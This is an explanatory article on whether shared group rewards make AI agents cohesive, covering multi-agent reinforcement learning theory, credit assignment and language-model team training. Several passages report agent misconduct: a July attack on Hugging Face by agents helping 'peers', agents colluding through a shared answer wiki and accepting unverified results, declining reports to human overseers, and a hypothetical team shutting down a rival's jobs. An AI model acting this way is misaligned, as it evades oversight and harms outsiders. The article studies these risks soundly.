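# Cohesion among AI agents trained on shared group rewards

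## What it means for AI agents to be rewarded as a group

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that observes, decides and acts over many steps. Developers increasingly run agents in groups. In *Noam Brown*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, explains that a single agent does better the longer it thinks, but people don't want to wait years for an answer, so a group of agents thinks in parallel instead. The interview appeared shortly after OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked on one mathematical problem for 88 hours. Some developers also train agents in groups using a shared reward, which gives every member the same score based on what the group achieved. Cohesion is the tendency of a group's members to stay aligned with one another, help one another and make sacrifices for the group. Whether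 shared rewards produce cohesion, and how cohesive agents treat those outside the group, were open questions in late 2026.

The questions had become pressing that July, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found reasoning about helping "peers" and "the collective". Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help others. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Brown has since said, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. This training may explain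 the behaviour, but Brown's description leaves open whether the agents in training received one score between them, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### Policies, rewards and copies

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that the actions that came before high rewards become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far. In a language model, the weights encode the policy. They are billions of numbers that together determine the probability of each possible next piece of text, or token. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

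The reward is an input to the training algorithm, and the agent need not know about it or want it. An agent that has learned to check a colleague's code may do so because checking often preceded high scores in training, and it may keep checking where nothing is scored. One therefore can't infer an agent's motives from the reward that trained it. Training on rewards is also imprecise. The simplest versions have to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to a right answer, according to the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. With a group of agents, they also have to identify which agent produced those tokens.

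A developer can run many copies of a model at once from the same weights. The copies differ only in context (their instructions, the messages they have received and the work they have done so far). In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an organisation of such copies, in which a chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists. They compare the shared weights to a gene pool. When a specialist's conduct contributes to a success, training strengthens that conduct in the weights every member uses. Such a system therefore has no separate individual for training to reward or punish. Training does not penalise an agent for giving up its own part of the work so that a copy can finish, provided the group's score goes up.

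### One reward, several points of view

The standard mathematical model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Two coding agents can illustrate its parts. Agent A writes a function that reads a log file and returns a list of dated records. Agent B writes a function that adds up those records by day. A single suite of twenty tests checks the finished program, with ten tests for each function.

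The state, s, is the whole situation: both specifications, all the code written so far, and the tests. Neither agent sees all of it. Each gets a private observation, here its own specification and any messages it receives. Each then chooses an action, a piece of code, without knowing what the other is writing at that moment. The new state depends only on the old state and the two actions, which is what "Markov" means. The agents share one reward, R(s, a₁, a₂), which depends on the state and both actions. Here it is the number of tests that pass.

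A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent. The best joint policy maximizes the expected total reward, E[Σ R(sₜ, a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ)]. Each agent's policy can use only what that agent has observed and done. If A passes on dates as text but B expects numbers, B's tests fail however good each half is by itself, and more care by only one agent would not have prevented the failure.

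*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to language models. In one of its tasks, two small models summarise the same Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. Part of the reward depends on the ratio between the summaries' lengths, and another part on how many words they share. Both parts compare the two summaries, so they can only be scored for the pair.

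The textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines cooperation by the reward function. In the wider class of games that includes the Dec-POMDP, each agent i may have its own reward Rᵢ, and the game is cooperative when R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. The coding example shows why this matters. Suppose the first draft passes eight of A's ten tests and four of B's, and A has time either to polish its own half, which would then pass nine, or to repair B's half, which would then pass eight.

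| How A's reward is computed | Gain from polishing A's half | Gain from repairing B's half |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: tests passed by A's half | +1 | 0 |
| Competitive: A's tests minus B's tests | +1 | −4 |
| Shared: all tests passed | +1 | +4 |

Helping B is A's best option only under the shared reward. But A would gain exactly as much by repairing old code that no agent had written, because the reward counts tests and doesn't include B's interests.

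In this model, a set of agents all receive the same reward, R, and everything outside that set is part of the state, including the person who ordered the program and a rival team on the same computer. Their interests count only insofar as they affect R. If agents A and B can finish on time by shutting down the rival team's jobs, and no test detects the damage, then their best joint policy is to shut them down. A single agent rewarded by the same tests would have the same reason to do it.

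### What comes bundled with a shared reward

Agents on a team usually share several things besides a reward, and any of these might cause behaviour that people attribute to the reward.

Identical weights matter most, and agents can have them without sharing a reward, though the two often occur together. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that all run on one policy but are rewarded for individual acts of communication. Sharing a piece of information earns credit for how much it reduces the team's surprisal (a sum of negative log probabilities across the agents), and a request earns credit for how much a truthful reply would reduce it. Liu and colleagues instead give each agent its own weights and all of them one reward. Copies of a model tend to respond alike to similar situations, so they may work well together, or fail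 together, without being trained as a team. About 95% of the agents in the July attack were instances of a single model, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from the attack that once one instance misbehaves in a given context, others are likely to follow.

Agents that share a task do not necessarily share a reward. A developer can have two agents work on one program and grade each on its own half. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work on fine-tuning several language models together typically used individual or role-specific rewards like these. Agents rewarded this way may still help each other, because each needs what the other produces. A developer could also pool the scores of agents doing unrelated jobs, so that they share a reward but have little occasion to interact.

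A prompt that tells agents to act as a team, or promises them a joint bonus, changes their input but not their weights. Its direct effect should disappear when the prompt is removed, whereas a disposition learned in training carries over to the next task. Evidence about cohesion therefore falls into three kinds, depending on whether the researchers trained agents on a shared reward, offered a joint bonus in a prompt, or did neither. Only the first kind bears directly on the effects of such training, and even there the effect of the shared reward is hard to separate from other influences. For example, the agents in Zarov and colleagues' study share a reward, weights, a task and a set of prompts that cast them as employees of one organisation.

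Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested an explanation of the July behaviour that doesn't require a shared reward. Developers train models to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a job for another model. A subagent is usually less effective if it ignores the other agents' instructions or the methods they have already found, so training should remove that habit. If a model encounters other models mostly in this kind of training, it may come to treat any model as a peer or a superior. This argument is based on how training works, not on an experiment, but it predicts that such models should be open to influence from other models in general, including ones from a different training group.

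### Three claims

People who say that team training makes agents cohesive may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Agents trained on a shared reward coordinate better. They choose actions that fit together, and the group achieves more.
2. They favour their group-mates. In otherwise identical situations they treat an agent from their own training group better than they treat an outsider, whether the outsider is another agent or a person.
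3. They act for the group against outsiders or against the people they serve.

Each claim on the list is more serious than the one before it, and each needs different evidence. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together, whatever their motives. If A and B both write dates as text, they have coordinated. Cohesion involves making sacrifices for another agent. Under a shared reward, repairing B's half raises A's own reward, so the repair is weak evidence of cohesion. A better test would be whether A still makes the repair when only its own half counts. Establishing in-group favouritism requires comparing how A treats B with how it treats a stranger, C, because even great generosity towards B could extend to strangers too. The evidence would be A helping B more when B and C ask for the same help and it requires the same sacrifice from A.

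Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved but goes against the rules or the interests of those they work for or deal with. Suppose that agents A and B agree to recognise the test inputs and return memorised answers. They have coordinated well, but the user is left with a useless program that passes its tests. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* uses the word in a similar sense for agents that shared answers on a public wiki, because they helped one another to score better by a route that the developers had not meant to leave open.

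An agent can work better with its group-mate than with a stranger without favouring the group-mate. Suppose agent A has written a thousand programs with B and has learned to write dates as text. When A is paired with C, which expects numbers, A fails. An observer who sees only the scores will find that A "does better by" B than by C, even though A has treated both alike. The problem also affects training, because an agent that cares about B, one that cares only about passing tests and one that merely has useful habits can all behave identically as long as B is the only partner. All three earn the same reward, so the reward can't select among them, and this kind of training leaves undetermined what they would do for C. Favouritism might still develop, as might a general readiness to help anyone, and only a trial with outsiders can show whether either has.

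The third claim doesn't follow from the first either, and it doesn't need the second. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which two agents are allowed to accept a result only on the basis of a complete log, but can communicate only through a 200-character channel, which is too short for any complete log. The rule therefore requires them to reject, and an episode counts as collusive when both accept. *PROVE* (2026) shows that in a game with the same temptation, accepting without evidence maximises the agents' reward, so the collusion is not a malfunction of the model. A penalty could reverse the incentive, but at the base model's success rate of 87% it would have to exceed about 11 on the game's scale of rewards. This threshold grows without limit as the agents become more competent, because accepting a peer's result without evidence is more rewarding when the peer is right more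 often. The agents in this analysis learn from rewards that they read in their context, before any training against collusion, and the analysis doesn't require them to care about each other.

Evidence from training on a shared reward is mixed, so it helps to keep the claims separate. During training, the organisations that Zarov and colleagues studied improved from 46.3% to 51.8% on average across 16 benchmarks held out from training, which is consistent with better coordination. No agent in their safety tests took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at every stage at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. However, reporting to human overseers declined persistently in two of three scenarios. An agent might stop reporting to shield its colleagues, which would support the third claim, but it might equally stop because reporting was never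 rewarded in training. Zarov and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but say that their experiments do not isolate the cause. Isolating it would require training the same model on the same tasks with the same prompts, once on individual rewards and once on a shared one, and then testing whom the agents report and whether it matters that the culprit is a stranger.

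## How a shared reward reaches each agent

The same algorithms can train agents on individual rewards or on a shared one. The only difference is the score that determines how far the algorithm shifts an agent's weights after each attempt.

### From the group's result to one agent's weights

Suppose the two coding agents from the earlier example have been passing 10 of their 20 tests on average, and their latest attempt passes 12. The training algorithm subtracts the average, which serves as a baseline, to get +2. It then adjusts each agent's weights in proportion to this +2, so that everything the agent wrote in this attempt becomes a little more likely in future. If A wrote better code than usual and B wrote worse code, the algorithm reinforces B's worse code too. Such mistakes average out over many attempts, because B's worse code will accompany low scores more often than high ones.

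Researchers call this rule the policy gradient. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, it is, for agent i:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ) · Rₜ ]

J is the expected total reward, πᵢ is the agent's policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the agent's own weights. The factor ∇ log πᵢ gives the direction to move those weights to make the action aᵢₜ more likely after the observation oᵢₜ. Rₜ, the group's reward from step t onwards, determines how far to move them. If each agent had an individual reward instead, the only change to the formula would be a subscript i on Rₜ.

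In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues applied the rule to agents with a common reward. They proved that if each agent adjusts only its own weights, using only its own observations and the common reward, the combined adjustment is exactly what a central controller made up of the same policies would receive. This holds because A's weights don't affect the probabilities of B's actions, so B's part of the formula drops out when the algorithm computes A's slope. Training on a shared reward therefore improves a team as if it were one agent with several outputs, even if the agents know nothing about one another.

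Training on a shared reward doesn't always find the best joint policy. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game in which the first agent can take a safe route worth 5 or a risky one. On the risky route, both agents must pick one of two actions, and they earn 10 if their picks match and lose 10 if they don't. If the second agent picks nearly at random, the first earns more on average by taking the safe route. The second agent's picks then never affect the reward, so training doesn't make them more predictable, and the team can remain at 5 indefinitely.

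When the agents are copies of one model, the algorithm can pool their updates into a single set of weights. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that if such training settles at a local optimum, no agent could raise the shared reward by changing only its own policy, though several agents changing together might.

### Noise from the other agents

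Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is the sum of their choices. Choosing 1 always adds 1 to the reward, so training should make every agent more likely to choose it. But each agent receives only the total, which also depends on the other agents' tosses. Each toss has a variance of 1/4, so the other agents add (N − 1)/4 to the variance of the reward an agent learns from.

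The table follows one agent whose baseline is the average reward, N/2. An update goes in the wrong direction if it makes choosing 1 less likely.

| Agents | Effect of own choice | Variance from the others | Updates in the wrong direction | Attempts to average before the noise is as small as the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.25 | 25% | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 24.75 | 42% | 99 |

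Suppose a hundred agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each receives the total as its reward. An agent's own choice changes the total by 1, while chance variation in the others' choices typically changes it by about 5. An agent may choose 1 while the other 99 total only 45. The reward of 46 is below the average of 50, so the algorithm makes choosing 1 less likely. About 50% of updates go in the right direction, 42% go in the wrong direction and 8% change nothing, so the agent learns, but slowly.

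The same pattern holds beyond coin tosses. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) splits the variance of an agent's update into a part from its own exploration and a part equal to (N − 1) times the noise from one other agent, a split it takes from *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021). Some rewards are even harder to learn from. In a binary-choice example in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially as agents join, even though the variance of the updates also falls. A team that scores only when all its members choose 1 has this problem, because with a hundred agents choosing by coin toss, almost every attempt scores zero and gives them nothing to learn from.

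### Working out who contributed

Researchers have developed several ways of doing credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the group's result. Wolpert and Tumer's answer was the difference reward. It compares the actual reward with the reward the group would have received had agent i taken some default action cᵢ while everyone else acted as before:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a with aᵢ replaced by cᵢ)

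The idea goes back to work on "collective intelligence". *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes a reward close to how much the whole system's utility would change if the agent had "never existed". In the coin game, with 0 as the default, the difference reward equals the agent's own choice, so the noise disappears. It is still a team reward. If A repairs B's half of the program and four more tests pass, A's difference reward is +4, as it would be under the plain shared reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls such rewards "factored", meaning that anything an agent does to raise its own reward also raises the group's, other things being equal.

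Computing the difference reward requires a sensible default action and a way to find out what would have happened if the agent had taken it, usually a simulator. Both are easy to supply for the coding agents, since one can rerun the tests without A's changes. It is less clear what "doing nothing" would be for a warehouse robot or a unit in a battle.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method known as COMA. During training, a separate network called a critic sees the whole situation and all the agents' actions, and learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow. COMA then computes for each agent:

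Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | oᵢ) · Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ)

The sum is the expected result if agent i chose again at random from its own policy while the others repeated their actions. In the coin game, an agent that chose 1 gets +0.5 and an agent that chose 0 gets −0.5, whatever the others did. Because the sum doesn't depend on the action the agent took, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and removes only noise.

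Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and all agents received the same reward for damage, kills and victory. COMA won more often than an otherwise similar method with an ordinary baseline in all four scenarios, by between 4 and 10 percentage points. With five marines on each side, COMA won 81% of its battles and the other method won 71%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of the scenarios, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. COMA also needs an accurate critic, which requires experience of the actions it compares. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) addresses this for continuous actions, such as steering, by letting the default action change during training so that the critic is well trained on it.

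In a third approach, value decomposition, the training algorithm learns how to divide the group's value among its members. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, abbreviated VDN, in which each agent has a network that estimates a value Qᵢ from its own observations and actions. The algorithm adds these values, Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N, and trains the sum to predict the shared reward. In one of the paper's games, two agents carry objects across a map and all points go to the team. The learned values still differed between the agents, with each agent's value rising when that agent was about to deliver something.

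VDN assumes that the team's total value is the sum of the agents' separate values. *QMIX* (2018) relaxes this by letting another network combine the values in more complicated ways, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the total (∂Q_total/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). Under either assumption, each agent can choose the action with its own highest value, and the joint action will have the highest estimated total. But some tasks satisfy neither assumption. In the coding example, whether A should write dates as text or as numbers depends on which format B chooses. No sum of separate values can represent this, and neither can QMIX when each agent must choose without knowing the other's choice.

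Methods for language models revive the older idea of checking what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider agents that communicate only through a written record. They replace a single message in the record, let the agents continue from there and compare the final rewards. Their formula for the remaining noise contains no term for the number of agents. With a two-agent team, their method used 37% fewer training tokens than a standard critic-based method. *COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution in a team of four small models that answer science questions in turn. When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, the final reward averaged 0.91, against 0.84 for a comparison method. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the comparison method had the higher average, though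 the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment used only ten questions, but the results are consistent with the idea that credit assignment matters most when success depends on every agent.

The sources disagree about the limits of better credit assignment. Yang and Liu argue that difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition all extract each agent's signal from the shared return, so noise from the other agents still grows with their number. This objection is fair when a critic has to learn from noisy returns, but weaker when one can rerun the task exactly, as Chen and colleagues do. Yang and Liu give each agent an additional signal from an engineering model of how the system should look, for example with work spread evenly over servers. This method trained up to 1,500 agents within about ten episodes. No comparable model exists for most of what language-model agents do,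 such as writing a good program.

Credit assignment changes how precisely an agent learns, but not which agents it has a reason to help. With an ideal method, A would learn to repair B's code sooner than it would from the raw team score.

### Lazy agents and free-riding

Poor credit assignment can also teach an agent to do nothing. Sunehag and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player is on average worse for the team than leaving the ball to the stronger one. The weaker player learns to avoid shooting, and so never improves. Two good players would score more than one, but the team would score fewer goals while the weaker player practised.

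In the same study, value decomposition alone did not prevent laziness in the carrying game when the map had a single corridor. Sharing weights between the agents did prevent it, because an agent can't stay unskilled when it also learns from its partner's experience. Weight sharing caused problems in another game, where one agent's actions were worth ten times as much as the other's.

Language models show similar behaviour. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a training framework in which one agent plans how to approach a problem and another carries out the reasoning. The study measures how much each step influences the text that follows. After joint training, the reasoning agent had less influence than before and often produced blank output at intermediate steps, which left the work to the planner and led to wrong answers. Instructions that discouraged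 trivial replies helped but did not restore its influence to the level of the untrained model.

This idleness looks like free-riding, which means taking a share of the group's reward without contributing. The usual economic explanation, that contributing burdens the individual, doesn't fit a fully shared reward, because any penalty for effort included in the reward falls on all agents equally. An agent whose idleness lowers the group's score also lowers its own reward by the same amount. Idleness can survive because the algorithm also reinforces an idle agent whenever its partner succeeds, and corrects this error only slowly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one method of training language-model teams on a single team reward does not directly address free-riding. Among the methods it covers, the survey rates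 Shapley values, which average what an agent adds to every possible subset of its team, as the most principled form of credit.

### Mixing own and team rewards

A developer can also make the reward only partly shared. If ρᵢ is agent i's own reward and ρ̄ is the team average, the mixed reward is

r′ᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄

where τ runs from 0, at which each agent receives only its own reward, to 1, at which all receive the average. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to train OpenAI Five and called τ "team spirit". OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Some rewards, such as those for collecting gold, went first to the hero that earned them, and others, such as the reward for winning,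 went to all five.

Berner and colleagues wanted the agents to play for the whole team (τ = 1), but they started at τ = 0.3 and raised it during training. A lower τ reduces the noise that teammates add to each agent's reward. In a coin game with five agents, where each agent's reward before sharing equals its own choice, the typical noise from the other four is 8% of the effect of the agent's own choice at τ = 0.3 and 100% at τ = 1. The agents could therefore learn basic fighting skills from a less noisy reward before learning teamwork.

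A small experiment on early training supports this order. τ = 0 worked best at the very beginning, and τ = 0.5 worked best at intermediate skill. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best late in training but did not test it separately. In a second full training run, they raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8, starting after about 13 days. They stopped before the planned increase to 1.0 because the new agent had already overtaken the old one. The new agent won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. A fully shared reward was evidently not necessary for strong team play, but the two runs differed in too many other ways to determine which τ was better. For a short time, the developers also varied τ at random from game to game and let the agents observe its value, hoping they would play selflessly in some games and selfishly in others. They saw no benefit and stopped.

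A low τ also has a drawback, as a public-goods game shows. Four agents can each give up 1 to add 3 to a common pot, which is split equally, so each agent gets 0.75 from a contribution. Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, but it raises the team's total by 3 − 1 = 2 and the team average by 0.5. If all four contribute, each ends up with 2. If only three contribute, the free-rider gets 2.25 and the contributors get 1.25 each, so an agent that learns only from its own payoff will learn to stop contributing.

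Under the mixed reward, contributing changes an agent's reward by

(1 − τ) · (−0.25) + τ · 0.5 = −0.25 + 0.75τ

which is positive once τ exceeds 1/3.

| τ | Change in the agent's reward from contributing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.025 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.35 |
| 1 | +0.5 |

OpenAI Five's starting value of 0.3 would be just below the threshold in this game, but the threshold depends on the payoffs, which are different in Dota 2, and on the size of the group. With N agents, the same cost of 1 and the same yield of 3, contributing raises an agent's reward only if τ exceeds (N − 3)/(N − 1). For a hundred agents, that is about 0.98. A large group therefore needs an almost fully shared reward if its members must make individual sacrifices for a modest common gain, but a shared reward is also noisiest in large groups. Developers who want such groups to cooperate have a strong reason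 to combine a high τ with good credit assignment.

### Whose payoffs count

The mixed reward for an agent in a group of N gives its own payoff weight (1 − τ) + τ/N and each group-mate's payoff weight τ/N. In OpenAI Five, these weights were 0.76 and 0.06 at τ = 0.3, and both were 0.2 at τ = 1. An outsider's payoff has weight zero for every τ. Raising τ makes helping a group-mate more rewarding, but it does not by itself reward harming outsiders.

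Berner and colleagues gave the Dota 2 agents a separate incentive to harm their opponents by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Each opponent's reward therefore had a weight of −0.2, whatever the value of τ. Early in training, a hero gained more from taking a point from an opponent than from giving a point to a group-mate.

An agent in training has a reason to help whoever shares its reward, even at its own expense if τ is high enough. As in the earlier example of agents A, B and C, this doesn't determine how the agent will treat a stranger it never met in training. A policy responds to observations, not to the list of agents whose scores the developer added together. If a message from a stranger looks exactly like one from a group-mate, the agent must respond to both in the same way, so it can favour its group-mates only if something it observes sets them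 apart.

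## How teams of language models are trained together

Most credit-assignment methods come from games and simulations. Many need a critic, which scales poorly when an action can be any text a language model might write. Liu and colleagues' method, multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO), does not use a critic. Instead, it has the team attempt each task several times and uses the average result as the baseline.

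### One score for each joint attempt

With the two coding agents from the earlier example, one step of training goes like this:

1. The team makes G separate attempts at the same task, say four. In each attempt, A and B write their halves of the program from their own instructions, without seeing each other's work.
2. A scoring program joins the two halves and gives each attempt one score, R.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average of the four scores from each score. For attempt g, this difference, the advantage, is Â(g) = R(g) − (1/G) Σ R(k), where the sum runs over all G attempts.
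4. The algorithm adjusts A's weights in proportion to the advantages, and then B's weights using the same advantages.

| Attempt | Tests passed by A's half | Tests passed by B's half | Team score | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 | +3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | −1 |

MAGRPO doesn't separate the agents' contributions. In the fourth attempt, B wrote its best code but A's half was poor, so training makes B's code less likely. As with the plain policy gradient, such errors average out only over further attempts.

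The word "group" in MAGRPO's name is misleading, because it refers to a batch of attempts at the same question rather than a team of agents. Liu and colleagues adapted the method from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm for training a single language model. The attempts in a batch don't interact or share a reward, and a higher score for one lowers the advantage of the others, since the advantages always add up to zero. If the second attempt in the table had scored 12 instead of 8, the average would have risen by 1 and every other attempt's advantage would have fallen by 1. MAGRPO has both a team (two agents) and a batch (four joint attempts), so one step produces eight pieces of code but only four scores. A developer's statement that it trained a model with GRPO is therefore not evidence that the model ever worked in a team.

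### What the agents learned from a fully shared reward

In addition to the Reddit summaries described earlier, Liu and colleagues had two agents expand the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction, with one writing the background and the other the methods. For both tasks they used two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For a Python coding task, they used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A helper agent wrote an auxiliary function, and a main agent wrote the required function, which could call the auxiliary one, without seeing the helper's code.

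The trained pairs scored much higher than untrained pairs that also worked in parallel. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score rose from 23.2 to 94.5 for the Reddit summaries and from 59.6 to 93.1 for the introductions. Much of the improvement on the summaries came from learning how long each one should be. Full marks required the long summary to be 1.6 to 3.2 times the length of the short one, a ratio that was not in the agents' prompts, and the score for structure rose from 25.9 to 98.7. For the introductions, full marks required roughly equal lengths, which two copies of one model tend to produce anyway. An untrained pair scored 87.7 on the introductions if the second agent could read the first agent's text before writing. The shared reward taught the agents to make their outputs fit together without seeing each other's text, but the fit was partly a matter of length.

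Coding is a harder test because the program has to work. Liu and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that two agents can sensibly divide. The larger single model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had slightly more parameters than the two agents combined.

| Percentage of tests passed | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
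| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Trained pair, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Trained pair, two turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| Larger single model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Larger single model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |

Training removed most of the disadvantage of working without communication, and the pair came to outperform the single model on problems well suited to being divided. The reward also included a bonus when the main function called the auxiliary function and added some logic of its own. This cooperation score rose much more than the test results did, going from 22.7 to 83.4 on HumanEval.

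The code that earned the bonus shows that the reward favoured cautious cooperation. In one problem, the program must return the larger of two values, which may be numbers or text. The helper's function converts only the first value to a number, so it can crash when the second is text. The main agent calls this function, catches any error, and then runs a complete solution of its own. Liu and colleagues found such fallbacks common. In other programs, the main agent handled special cases and left the core of the problem to the helper, or called the helper's function repeatedly inside a loop. The loop fails when the helper's function is wrong, and with little training data suited to cooperation, the main agent usually settled on a more cautious arrangement. A fully shared reward thus taught the main agent to protect the team from the helper's mistakes, which improves coordination without any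 special reliance on the helper.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing the reward. The untrained pairs had no practice on the tasks or the scoring rules, and no pairs trained on individual rewards were included. Liu and colleagues argue for a joint reward over individual ones on theoretical grounds. Suppose each of two agents picks action X or Y, and the team earns 10 if both pick X, 7 if they pick differently and 0 if both pick Y. A developer might turn these totals into individual rewards by splitting the 10 equally and splitting the 7 into 6 for the agent that picked Y and 1 for the other. If one agent picks X, the other then earns 6 by picking Y but only 5 by picking X. The agents can therefore settle on different actions and earn a total of 7 instead of 10. Another split would avoid this problem, but suitable splits become harder to find with more agents and longer tasks,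 and a joint reward doesn't require one.

### Rewarding an agent for what the others do next

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, trained language models to debate. Each agent first answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several turns, and a majority vote decides the final answer. A verifier, which is another trained network, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The reward for an agent's answer at turn t combines the verifier's score for that answer, V, with the average score of all the agents' later answers, V̄:

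R = [ V(own answer at t) + Σ γᵏ · V̄(turn t + k) ] / (1 + Σ γᵏ)

The sums run over the remaining turns, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later turns. Suppose there are three turns and γ = 1. An agent whose first answer scores 0.2 but whose group then averages 0.8 and 0.9 receives (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.63. If its first answer had scored 0.6 and the group had then averaged 0.5 twice, it would have received 0.53. A wrong answer can therefore earn more than a better one if it contains an idea that improves the group's later answers. At the last turn, no later answers remain, so the reward depends only on the agent's own answer.

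Park and colleagues trained copies of Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Their formulation gives each agent separate parameters for each turn. Before training, debate hardly helped with the mathematics. At the second turn, 10.2% of answers changed from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong. After training, 14.3% changed from wrong to right and only 2.3% from right to wrong. The sharp fall in changes from right to wrong suggests that the agents didn't merely learn to agree with one another.

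To test whether the agents had simply become better at mathematics, Park and colleagues also gave them the questions without other agents' answers. The untrained model got 60.9% right, and the models trained for the second and third turns got 60.4% and 61.1%. The improvement therefore came from how the agents used one another's answers. The improvement also carried over to other tasks. After training only on the logic questions, a team of three raised its accuracy on mathematics from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns of debate, while an untrained team's accuracy fell to 64.0%. Training on mathematics gave a smaller improvement on the logic questions, from 48.2% to 50.7%.

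Imitation worked less well than reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the best 1,280 of 12,800 debates between untrained models. Its accuracy on mathematics at the third turn was 11.4 percentage points below the untrained model's. Copying successful debates evidently doesn't teach a model when to change its answer, though a larger or better-chosen set of examples might. Extra rewards for persuading other agents with correct answers did not help either, and a wider set of such incentives helped only modestly.

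Park and colleagues also argue that training a model alone can't produce effective collaboration. They illustrate this with a game in which agents repeatedly choose between working independently, for a reward R_ind, and collaborating, for a smaller immediate reward R_col. Once the agents have collaborated enough, each receives the larger reward R_syn. In the shortest version, an agent whose partner collaborates with probability π should collaborate only if

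(R_syn − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the partner would have to collaborate at least 75% of the time. In longer versions of the game, an agent that had adapted to a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. The game shows why a model trained with an unresponsive partner might learn to work alone, but the result depends on the chosen rewards, and the game involves no language model.

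### Training apart and training together

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Together*, tested the same idea with language models. In one task, two agents find a path across a 10 × 10 grid. One agent uses tools, such as search programs it writes itself, and the other plans the route. They compared training two copies of Qwen3-1.7B as a team with training them separately and then pairing them.

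| Agents | Paths found |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5% |
| Each agent after training alone | 11% and 14.5% |
| The same two agents combined | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| Two agents trained together, with roles swapped | 6% |

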